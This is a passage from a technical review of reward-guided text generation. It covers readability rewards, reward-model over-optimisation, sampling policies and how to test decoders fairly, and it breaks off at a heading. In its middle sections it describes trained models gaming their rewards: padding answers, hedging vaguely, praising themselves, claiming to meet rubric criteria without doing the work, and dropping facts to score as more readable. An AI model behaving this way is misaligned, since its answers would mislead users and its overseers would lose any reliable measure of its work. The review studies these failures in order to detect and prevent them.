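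The scorer judged all of the best model's A1 texts to be at the right level, but three native speakers with a background in linguistics gave a sample of them only 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for preserving the content. Most scores for A2 and B1 were above 4.7. A separate annotator found that the grammar matched the requested level in 45 of 60 texts. One original sentence explained that expensive land had led builders to put houses close together, with windows facing dark courtyards. The A1 version leaves out both the land and the reason the houses are close together. In translation, it begins "The city is expensive. The houses are close together."

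### Keeping the facts

Simplifying a text usually means removing something, and qualifications and lists are easy to remove. Qiu's team tested how much information remained after using GRPO with a reward that subtracts points for distance from a grade 6 reading level, for medical terms and for trivial answers. The reward does not measure accuracy. They gave each answer to GPT-4o-mini as a reference text for a multiple-choice question. The table shows averages over all 533 questions for a version of GRPO that puts more weight on the tokens of medical terms.

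| Model | Version | Grade level | Medical terms | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | – | 5.1% | 75.6% |
| | Prompted for grade 6 | 6.0 | 3.5% | 77.7% |
| | Trained | 5.8 | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 9.1 | 4.3% | 84.6% |
| | Prompted for grade 6 | 4.4 | 3.1% | 74.1% |
| | Trained | 5.4 | 1.0% | 79.5% |

Across the three models, this training reduced the grade level by an average of 41.4%. For Llama, however, a prompt reached grade 6 without any loss of accuracy, so training mainly removed medical terms and lost information as a result. For Qwen, the prompt went below the target, to grade 4.4, and training preserved more of the content because it stayed closer to the target. One trained model, asked about drugs for high cholesterol, named statins but merged the other classes into a single vague sentence, so a patient who takes one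 of the other drugs would not find it in the answer.

The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well, and the way the program combines the two scores affects which text wins. Here are two made-up candidates:

| Candidate | Readability | Meaning kept | Sum | Product | Readability, if at least 0.7 of the meaning remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple, with omissions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
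| Fairly simple, nearly complete | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The summed reward favours the text with omissions, because extra readability can offset lost content. Re-RIGHT's meaning reward helps preserve the text as a whole, but a single omission lowers it only slightly. If one sentence in ten loses a qualification such as "in adults over 65", the original still implies the new version but not the reverse, so the meaning score falls by 0.05. With the 2:1:1 weights, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the vocabulary score offsets this.

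Ribeiro's team also tried weighted sums of the readability reward and an automatic measure of similarity to the source article. With lookahead, FactCC rose from 0.56 with readability alone to 0.59 when the similarity measure had 35% of the weight and 0.63 when it had 65%, but readability control worsened somewhat. With reinforcement learning, FactCC stayed at 0.64 or 0.65 whatever the mixture.

Laban's team multiplied their scores for simplicity, fluency and coverage of the original, which penalizes omissions more heavily as the text loses more of its meaning. They also set the reward to zero if the text is shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the original, or if it contains a name that the original does not. Such rules are blunt, and the second one forbids replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia" even when that is accurate. It also would not have caught the basketball match at the Emirates,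 because the article mentioned the stadium.

Hard thresholds can also slow learning, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt if every answer fails the threshold. For factual writing, a sensible compromise is to multiply readability by the share of supported claims at first, then introduce a minimum share once most answers can meet it. The reward also needs a measure of coverage, such as recall.

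### Tests with real readers

Only a few studies have checked whether people understand the simplified text. Laban's team used reinforcement learning to train a model that simplifies news stories. People completed a comprehension task 18% faster with the simplified versions than with the originals, and were just as accurate. Some of the time saved may come from the texts being shorter.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts, or both, and answer multiple-choice questions. They wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so omitting a tested fact would lower scores on the simplified text. Simplification raised correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points (95%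 confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). For biomedical papers the gain was 14.6 points. The overall gain was still about 4 points when readers could not look back at the text.

Google's team had one Gemini model rewrite the simplification prompt 824 times, without reinforcement learning, and kept the prompts with the highest readability score minus an error score. The same objective could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but it would need to penalize errors more heavily. Readability is scored from 1 to 10, while each missing claim subtracts 0.2 points and each false addition subtracts 0.4. A model trained on it could therefore drop four claims to gain one point of readability and still raise its total score.

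The evidence for pairing a frozen model with a learned guide concerns reading effort. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a small GPT-2 model trained on eye-tracking data to predict how long readers look at each word. At every step, the program takes the eight leading candidates and adds each one's predicted reading time, multiplied by a weight, to its log-probability. A negative weight favours text that takes less time to read. The method resembles value-guided decoding, except that the guide scores only the text so far and learned from eye-tracking data rather than rewards.

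Twelve native and twelve non-native speakers of English read short stories written by Llama 3.2 3B with weights of −2, 0 and 2. Reading times and perceived difficulty both changed in the intended direction, though making text harder worked better than making it easier. Shorter and better-known words explained the whole reduction in reading time. Unlike a Flesch reward, the guide did not make text easier by splitting sentences, which tended to get longer as words got simpler. Weights above 3 or below −3 sometimes made the model repeat itself.

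Each story came with one comprehension question, used only to check that participants were paying attention, and they answered 94% correctly overall. The experiment therefore measured how much effort the stories took to read, not how well people understood them. Fiction also avoids the main difficulty of simplifying factual writing, which is keeping the details of the source.

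## What goes wrong when text is optimised against a reward model

In several of the readability experiments, the reward went up while a quality it didn't measure went down. This is over-optimisation, in which raising the proxy reward past some point lowers the true reward. Picking the highest-scoring text from a group is enough to cause it, even if the model hasn't learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

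### Why the winner's score is too high

A reward model's score for a text is the text's true quality plus an error. A text can score highest because it is good, because the model overrates it, or both, so the highest-scoring texts are overrated on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

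Suppose that a text's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 texts then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Its average quality is still higher than that of a text picked at random, which is 0. With more samples, average quality would keep rising, at half the rate of the score. Noise of this kind makes the score overstate the selected text's quality, but it cannot make average quality fall as the number of samples grows.

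Optimising against a reward model lowers quality only if the model is least accurate where its scores are highest. This is common, because reward models are trained on ordinary text and then used to score text selected for being extreme. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

Here is a simple case. The proxy reward of a random answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The true reward equals the proxy up to 0.9 and is zero above that. In best-of-n, the highest of n scores is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the mean true reward is

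∫ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, from 0 to 0.9, = n/(n+1) · 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

| n | Mean proxy reward | Chance that the winner is above 0.9 | Mean true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 0.405 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 27% | 0.492 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 57% | 0.344 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 81% | 0.157 | 1.84 |

Choosing from three samples works best. With 16, the chosen answer is much worse on average than a single random one, even though more samples appear to help when judged by the proxy alone.

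The last column is log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. This is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners, since log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. For a real model the formula is an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero however many samples the program takes. The bound grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 for best-of-1,000, so a small KL divergence does not prove safety, and in this example the damage starts at 0.43.

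The reward-tilted distribution that value-guided decoders aim for has the same weakness. In the example, the mean true reward rises to about 0.46 as β falls to 0.4, then drops to 0.29 at β = 0.1. A perfect value function would not prevent this drop, because it would still predict the proxy reward rather than the true reward.

### Measured curves

Most later work builds on the measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. Then they optimised against the proxies with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked how the gold model scored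 the results.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it (this β is not the penalty weight in value-guided decoding). The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β). With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or roughly best-of-150. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked that it still held up to 60,000.

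Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

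One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. The gold model, which stands in for human judgment, can therefore be wrong too, and the curves may not match human judgments.

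In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that the rise and fall is inevitable. Their theorem covers methods with one strength setting, such as n, and has two conditions. Raising the setting must steadily shift probability towards texts with higher proxy scores, and the derivative of a text's log-probability with respect to the setting must increase with its proxy score. Best-of-n meets both, since that derivative is 1/n + log u. They conclude that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, the mean true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily.

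The theorem as printed is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for proxy scores between 0.5 and 0.8 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The mean true reward under best-of-n is then 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 3, falls to 0.18 at n = 15 and rises to 0.63 at n = 100, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward, averaged over texts with the same proxy score, changes direction at most once as that score increases. Many real scorers probably come close to meeting this condition, but it isn't guaranteed.

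Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which the derivative of the mean true reward is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. In the example with the flaw above 0.9, the solution is n = 2.62, which rounds to 3. When the curve turns twice, a root-finder may land in the valley. Computing the mean true reward for a handful of values of n, on the same data, avoids that risk.

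HedgeTune also tunes a softer version of best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). When λ is zero, the proxy has no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf's team reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5% only. With a tuned λ, the soft version got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was around 50 or more. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on the preferences of a larger reward model, with up to a quarter of the labels flipped. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Some proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best λ for those was zero.

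HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these once, before deployment, from a more expensive judge. Their own "true" rewards all came from reward models, but for factual text the sample could be a few hundred answers that people have checked by hand.

Discarding answers that fail a fact-checker and then picking the most readable of the rest can go wrong, because the fact-checker lets some bad answers through and the reward model may score those highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this arrangement with a safety filter. Suppose that 1% of all answers are bad, pass the filter and score higher than any good answer. Best-of-100 then returns a bad answer 63% of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time, even though the filter's average accuracy looks excellent.

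In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the answers, the share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were identical, so the difference came from the ranking alone. A readability score could easily have the same effect as Beaver, because removing a sentence's qualifications makes it both easier to read and more likely to be wrong.

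Wachi and colleagues also prove that limiting how far a method shifts the probabilities of answers limits how much the share of bad answers can change. Let κ be the share of bad answers among those that pass the filter. Let C be the average, over the answers a method returns, of how many times more likely the method has made each one. The share of bad answers then cannot differ from κ by more than √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)). If κ is 1% and C is 2, the share can still reach 11%. If C is 1, the probabilities have not changed and the share stays at 1%.

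### How over-optimisation looks on the page

In an early case, described in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser in three ways: to predict the words of reference summaries, to maximise ROUGE-L, and on a mixture of both. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
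|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest scores and by far the worst text. One summary of a motor-racing story trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the conventionally trained model's summary of the same story. The decoder could not repeat any three-word sequence, so it produced fragments instead. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

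Current systems write fluent sentences, which makes the damage harder to see. Many are trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each question that a language model checks answers against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and scientific questions and compared it with the original model. On the medical questions, three leading models preferred the trained version for 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original for 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

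**Length** is the most common symptom, and the rubrics help explain it. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that reward models trained on human preferences also often favour longer answers, even when the extra length adds no substance. A team can test for this by plotting answer length against training steps and comparing scores among answers of equal length.

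**Repetition** is easy to measure by counting repeated word sequences. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), rubric training raised the repetition score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray non-English tokens appeared in its stories. A different scheme that compared answers in pairs and used a training curriculum lowered the score to 7.52. Counting word sequences misses points repeated in different words. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models also pad their answers by restating points, adding elaborate formatting and using empty phrases.

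**Hedging** takes two forms, stock disclaimers and vagueness. A stock disclaimer can earn rubric points on almost any medical question. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lists a preference for vagueness, meaning broad statements that touch on many aspects without giving concrete information. A factuality reward can also encourage vagueness, because "the treaty dates from the nineteenth century" is harder to refute than "the treaty dates from 1848". Precision rewards similarly encourage a model to say less. A falling number of names, dates and figures per hundred words is a warning sign.

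**Confident claims** can earn reward even when the work they describe hasn't been done. During the training runs in *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. When a judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such statements and quote the supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from stricter grading in general. By then, all eight answers had full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric gave GRPO no further training signal on those prompts.

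**Stock phrases** score well when the reward model is biased towards them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models respond to the styles of particular model families, which pushes training towards familiar phrasing whatever its quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such flaws by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit a bonus for specific words around training step 116 and a bonus for self-praise only around step 478. It exploited a bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, so the flaws it finds first are hard to spot by looking for odd writing.

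Training with the self-praise bonus made the model worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with a clean reward. But Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, showed the opposite. The self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and its clean counterpart scored 8.5, so a second automatic judge may also favour self-praise.

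*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several misleading features at once, so correcting for one shifts optimisation towards the others. After adding a length penalty, for example, a team should check whether stock phrases and false confidence have become more common.

### Is it safer to tune only the sampling settings?

There is a good case for tuning only how the model samples. A sampling policy cannot change how the frozen model ranks tokens, and its settings stay within a fixed range. It could not have learned to praise its own answers unless the model was already likely to produce such praise. The policy is also easy to switch off.

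The limits are looser than they sound, however. Suppose every token had the probabilities from the three-token example (0.665, 0.245 and 0.090). A temperature of 0.2, the lowest available to Bhardwaj's policy, would give a KL divergence of 0.37 per token, or 112 over 300 tokens. Best-of-60,000 sampling gives a total of 10. Real text contains many near-certain tokens on which temperature has little effect, but even a tenth of 112 would exceed 10. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though, so these figures don't show that a low temperature is 11 times as dangerous. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes add divergence without affecting any reward, while a tiny, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal.

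A per-token policy can easily make such changes. Suppose that after each sentence the model has a 70% chance of continuing and a 30% chance of ending the answer. At a temperature of 1, answers average 3.3 sentences. If the policy lowers the temperature to 0.5 only at the ends of sentences, the chance of ending falls to 15.5% and the average rises to 6.4 sentences. If it also sets top-p to 0.8 there, the end marker is never sampled, because continuing now has a probability of 84.5%, and the answer runs to the length limit. Both settings are within the range that Bhardwaj's team allowed. A policy trained on a reward that overvalues length would learn to lengthen answers this way, without changing the rank of any token.

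A sampling policy can also produce the other symptoms. A low temperature makes stock phrases and loops more likely, and it makes hedges rarer. If the model gives "was" a probability of 0.7 and "may have been" 0.3, a temperature of 0.25 cuts the hedge's probability to about 3%. A sampling policy probably learns to raise whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise, as Bhardwaj's seems to have done with repetition and length. No published study appears to have tracked true quality while a sampling policy trained, so it is unknown how soon such a policy over-optimises.

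The claim of safety is strong for per-prompt policies and much weaker for per-token ones. A per-prompt policy with six presets can produce only six kinds of answer to a given prompt. A team can test every preset for accuracy beforehand and remove the bad ones, and the policy's average result on a prompt can then never be worse than that of the worst remaining preset. A per-token policy with four temperatures has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of settings for a 300-token answer, too many to check in advance. The claim does not extend to value-guided decoding at all, because a small β lets the decoder optimise the proxy as far as the frozen model's text allows.

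### Which remedies work

**Early stopping** has the most direct support, provided that the stopping point is based on something other than the training reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with a cheap judge and graded them every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. For an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%.

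The team also proposed a remedy of their own. At each step, the program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so that no single one pays every time. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
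| Scientific | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Scientific | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline and raised the late score on scientific questions by 7 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have raised it by 17 instead. The peak score is slightly inflated because it is the best of about 30 checkpoints, but this effect is far too small to explain the 10-point gap. Dropping criteria is most useful to a team that cannot tell where the peak is.

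Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the prompt, had the model write ten answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three reference judges' score. The training reward kept rising almost to the end of every run, so it didn't show when to stop. The method would need changes for a sampling policy, because a top-p cut-off gives some of the answers a probability of zero.

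In the experiments by Gao's team, the widely used **KL penalty** made the gold score level off earlier but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It worked like early stopping, but with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores. The team warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In a value-guided decoder, the penalty weight β itself controls the strength of the guidance, so choosing it again requires some true scores.

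Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the limit should grow with the data behind the reward model. If M is the number of human comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The KL divergence K should stay near log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A higher K risks over-optimisation, and a lower one leaves some of the reward model's information unused. With ten times as many comparisons, K can rise by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples. The formula does not give the right limit for a particular project, because it omits a constant that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt generalise to others.

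The team tested the data half of the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. For larger proxies, √log M fitted better. Both logarithmic forms fitted far better than M or √M.

**Fresh labels** of the same kind therefore bring slowly diminishing returns. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Labels on text that the current policy writes should help more, because they cover the region where the old reward model is wrong. Gao's team calculate that splitting one long optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the gold score. This relies on their fitted curve and two simplifying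 assumptions, and they did not test it. They did find that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using 8,000 different comparisons improved them, but going through the same 2,000 four times hardly helped.

**Reward ensembles** score each text with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. They work when the models make different mistakes. If two models each overrate a random 10% of texts, both will overrate only 1%, but if they overrate the same 10%, the second model doesn't help. A preference for length has appeared in reward models from the first applications to 2026, so any ensemble is likely to have it too. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

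One strong judge may work better than several weak ones. In the medical training runs by Mahmoud's team, the reference judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria newly credited by a weak training judge at the start of training, and 65% by the end. With a strong training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong judge also reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Some loss remained because even a perfect judge rewards incomplete answers when the rubric is incomplete.

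**Rule-based rewards** avoid the errors of a learned scorer. Wu describes them as simpler and usually more stable, but tied to one task. They work only as well as the rule matches the goal. Checking that a package exists, or that a date matches a database, tests the goal directly. ROUGE and the Flesch formulas are also rules, and models have exploited both. In the 2017 study, Paulus and colleagues made the summaries readable by adding ordinary word prediction as a second training signal. They gave it a weight of just 0.0016, against 0.9984 for ROUGE, and readability rose from 4.18 to 7.04, higher than with word prediction alone. The two losses have different scales, so the weights understate the influence of word prediction. A sampling policy never learns to predict words, so it has no equivalent signal and its reward has to include fluency explicitly.

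## Testing whether a learned decoding policy is worth using

A higher reward after training does not show that a policy is worth using. The reward may rise more than the quality of the text does, and even a real improvement may be no larger than the gain from a better fixed temperature or a clearer prompt. A useful test compares the policy with these simpler options, starting with the simplest, so that a team can stop as soon as one matches the policy.

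### The test, step by step

1. Split the prompts into three groups: one for training the policy, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra work, and use the final group only once.
2. Tune the fixed settings with as many scored answers as the policy's training used. If training scored 20,000 answers, the team can try 40 combinations of temperature and top-p with 500 answers each. The candidates should include the policy's own average settings, a comparison missing from the study by Bhardwaj's team. Random choices from the policy's menu, like the untrained mixture that Su and colleagues used, show how much of the gain needs any learning at all.
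3. Improve the prompt, and use the improved version for every method. For Llama's health answers in the tests by Qiu's team, a prompt alone was enough.
4. Give best-of-n the same computation. A value-guided decoder that doubles the computation per answer competes with best-of-2. A sampling policy adds little to each request, but its training counts too. If training generated 20,000 answers and the policy will serve 10,000 requests before a new model replaces it, that is two extra answers per request, so best-of-3 is the fair comparison. HedgeTune or a few trial values can show whether a smaller n works better.
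5. Score the answers with measures that played no part in training. For factual accuracy, use a different claim checker and have people verify a few hundred claims. For readability, ask comprehension questions based on the source text. Report length, number of claims and refusals next to every score.
6. Have people compare the texts in random order, without knowing which method produced them. Many prompts with a few readers each are better than many readers on a handful of texts.
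7. Train the policy at least three times with different random seeds and report the spread. Drawing new answers from one trained policy does not show whether another training run would work as well.
8. Test the policy in a new domain without retraining it, then consider a newer model. A policy that reads hidden states has to be retrained for each model, because another model's internal vectors mean different things. The comparison that matters is therefore between the old model with the policy and the new model with one well-tuned setting.

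If the gain has disappeared by step 4, the team can stop there and save the cost of human readers.

### How unequal tuning can create a gain: the dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling shows why step 2 matters. It keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Nguyen's team reported that it beat top-p and other rules, and their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to the ICLR conference in 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found no support for the claim that min-p improves quality, diversity or the balance between them.

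One problem was that, in a test where GPT-4 Turbo judged creative writing, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even when no setting is better than the others. Suppose that every setting of every method is correct 72% of the time, and that each score comes from its own 500 questions, which gives a standard error of 2 points. On average, the best of 20 settings then scores 75.7%, the best of 10 scores 75.1% and the best of two scores 73.1%. The method with 20 settings appears 2.6 points better than the method with two, although they are equally good. The effect is smaller if all the settings answer the same questions, because some of the luck then affects them all alike.

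The published win rates, measured against plain sampling at a temperature of 1, were also selected unevenly. The paper reported the higher of two results for min-p, 52.01% rather than 50.14%, but the lower of two for top-p, 50.07% rather than 50.43%. Each result has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so none of the differences means much.

In the revised paper by Nguyen and colleagues, the best result was a win rate of 56.54%, with min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 1.5. A run with the same settings and a different random seed scored 52.86%, which is less than half the original lead over 50%, and its margin of error includes 50%.

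To compare the samplers fairly, Schaeffer's team tested 18 models on GSM8K, at 31 temperatures and with up to six cut-off values per sampler. They drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler, recorded the best score, and averaged the results over 150 repeats. This gives every sampler the same advantage from many tries, though it does not remove that advantage. According to Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the models, and top-p did better on the other three.

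Nguyen's team objected that the prompt format, which came from their own public notebook, was meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer's team reran the test with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models. The main sweeps took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, but a team testing one model on one task needs only a small fraction of that.

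**The human ratings.** People rated sets of three short stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The original paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. These are the mean diversity ratings, with the cut-off values in the column headings:

| Temperature | Plain, first group | Top-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.2 | Plain, second group | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
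| 1 | 7.08 | 2.40 | 5.83 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.66 | 1.83 | 6.91 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 7.04 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

A top-p of 0.1 is close to greedy decoding, so it produced stories that were similar to one another. Nguyen's team combined all the settings in one statistical test, and this poor choice for top-p accounted for much of min-p's lead. Schaeffer's team ran 12 separate tests on the second group, comparing min-p with both rivals on quality and diversity at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for running 12 tests, the only significant result was that min-p had higher quality than plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

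Another weakness of the ratings is that every participant read the same three stories for each setting, so recruiting more people would not have shown whether other stories from the same setting would score as well. Plain sampling has no cut-off, so both of its columns use the same settings, yet at a temperature of 1 its ratings differ by 0.58, while min-p's lead over plain sampling in the second group is only 0.08. Step 6 therefore calls for many prompts.

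Schaeffer's team had raised these points with Nguyen's team before publishing them. In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, and ran a second human study with longer stories and more sensible top-p values. They defended comparisons at a fixed temperature, arguing that users commonly choose one, and cited outside replications of min-p's advantage at medium and high temperatures. They still conclude that min-p gives better quality and diversity. Schaeffer's team disagreed with their reading of the second study, pointing out that wherever min-p led, its ratings were lower than its own ratings at other settings.

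Nguyen's team also found that the software for their first study cut off unlikely tokens before applying the temperature, which weakens the effect of the cut-off. In the three-token example, applying a temperature of 0.5 and then a top-p of 0.8 leaves only the first token. If top-p is applied first, the second token remains, with a probability of 0.119. Anyone comparing a policy with a fixed setting should check that both apply these steps in the same order.

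The evidence fits the view that min-p limits the damage at high temperatures but does not raise the best score a well-tuned sampler can reach. But Schaeffer's team swept only one benchmark, and they say more research is needed before concluding that all samplers perform alike.

### How many questions the test needs

A small gain needs a large test. Suppose that a fixed setting answers 72% of questions correctly and the policy answers 74%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each method answers its own set of questions, the number per method is

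n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.72 × 0.28 + 0.74 × 0.26] / 0.02² ≈ 7,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A common rule of thumb, 16 × p × (1 − p) / difference², gives about 7,900 questions per method. With 500 questions per method, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 7.5 points or more.

Pairing the methods, so that both answer the same questions, reduces this number. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which method is better. What matters is the share d of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and the formula becomes roughly

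n = 7.85 × d / 0.02²

| Only the policy is right | Only the fixed setting is right | d | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 7,700 |
| 11% | 9% | 20% | 3,900 |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 3% | 1% | 4% | 800 |

In the top row, the two methods' results are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. The lower rows are more realistic because two decoders for the same frozen model usually succeed and fail on many of the same questions. A pilot with 200 questions gives a rough estimate of d.

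Random sampling also adds noise, since a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, even with the same decoding settings. Drawing several answers per question and averaging their scores reduces this noise. This allows a test to use fewer questions, which helps when they are scarce or expensive to write, but it does not save computation.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because an answer about an unfamiliar person is likely to contain several errors. If each answer contains 20 claims and the correlation between claims in an answer is 0.1, the effective number of claims is the total divided by 2.9 (1 + 19 × 0.1). A test with 8,000 claims from 400 answers therefore provides about as much information as 2,800 independent claims. The simplest solution is to compute one score per answer and compare the paired scores.

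### Do current models still respond to temperature?

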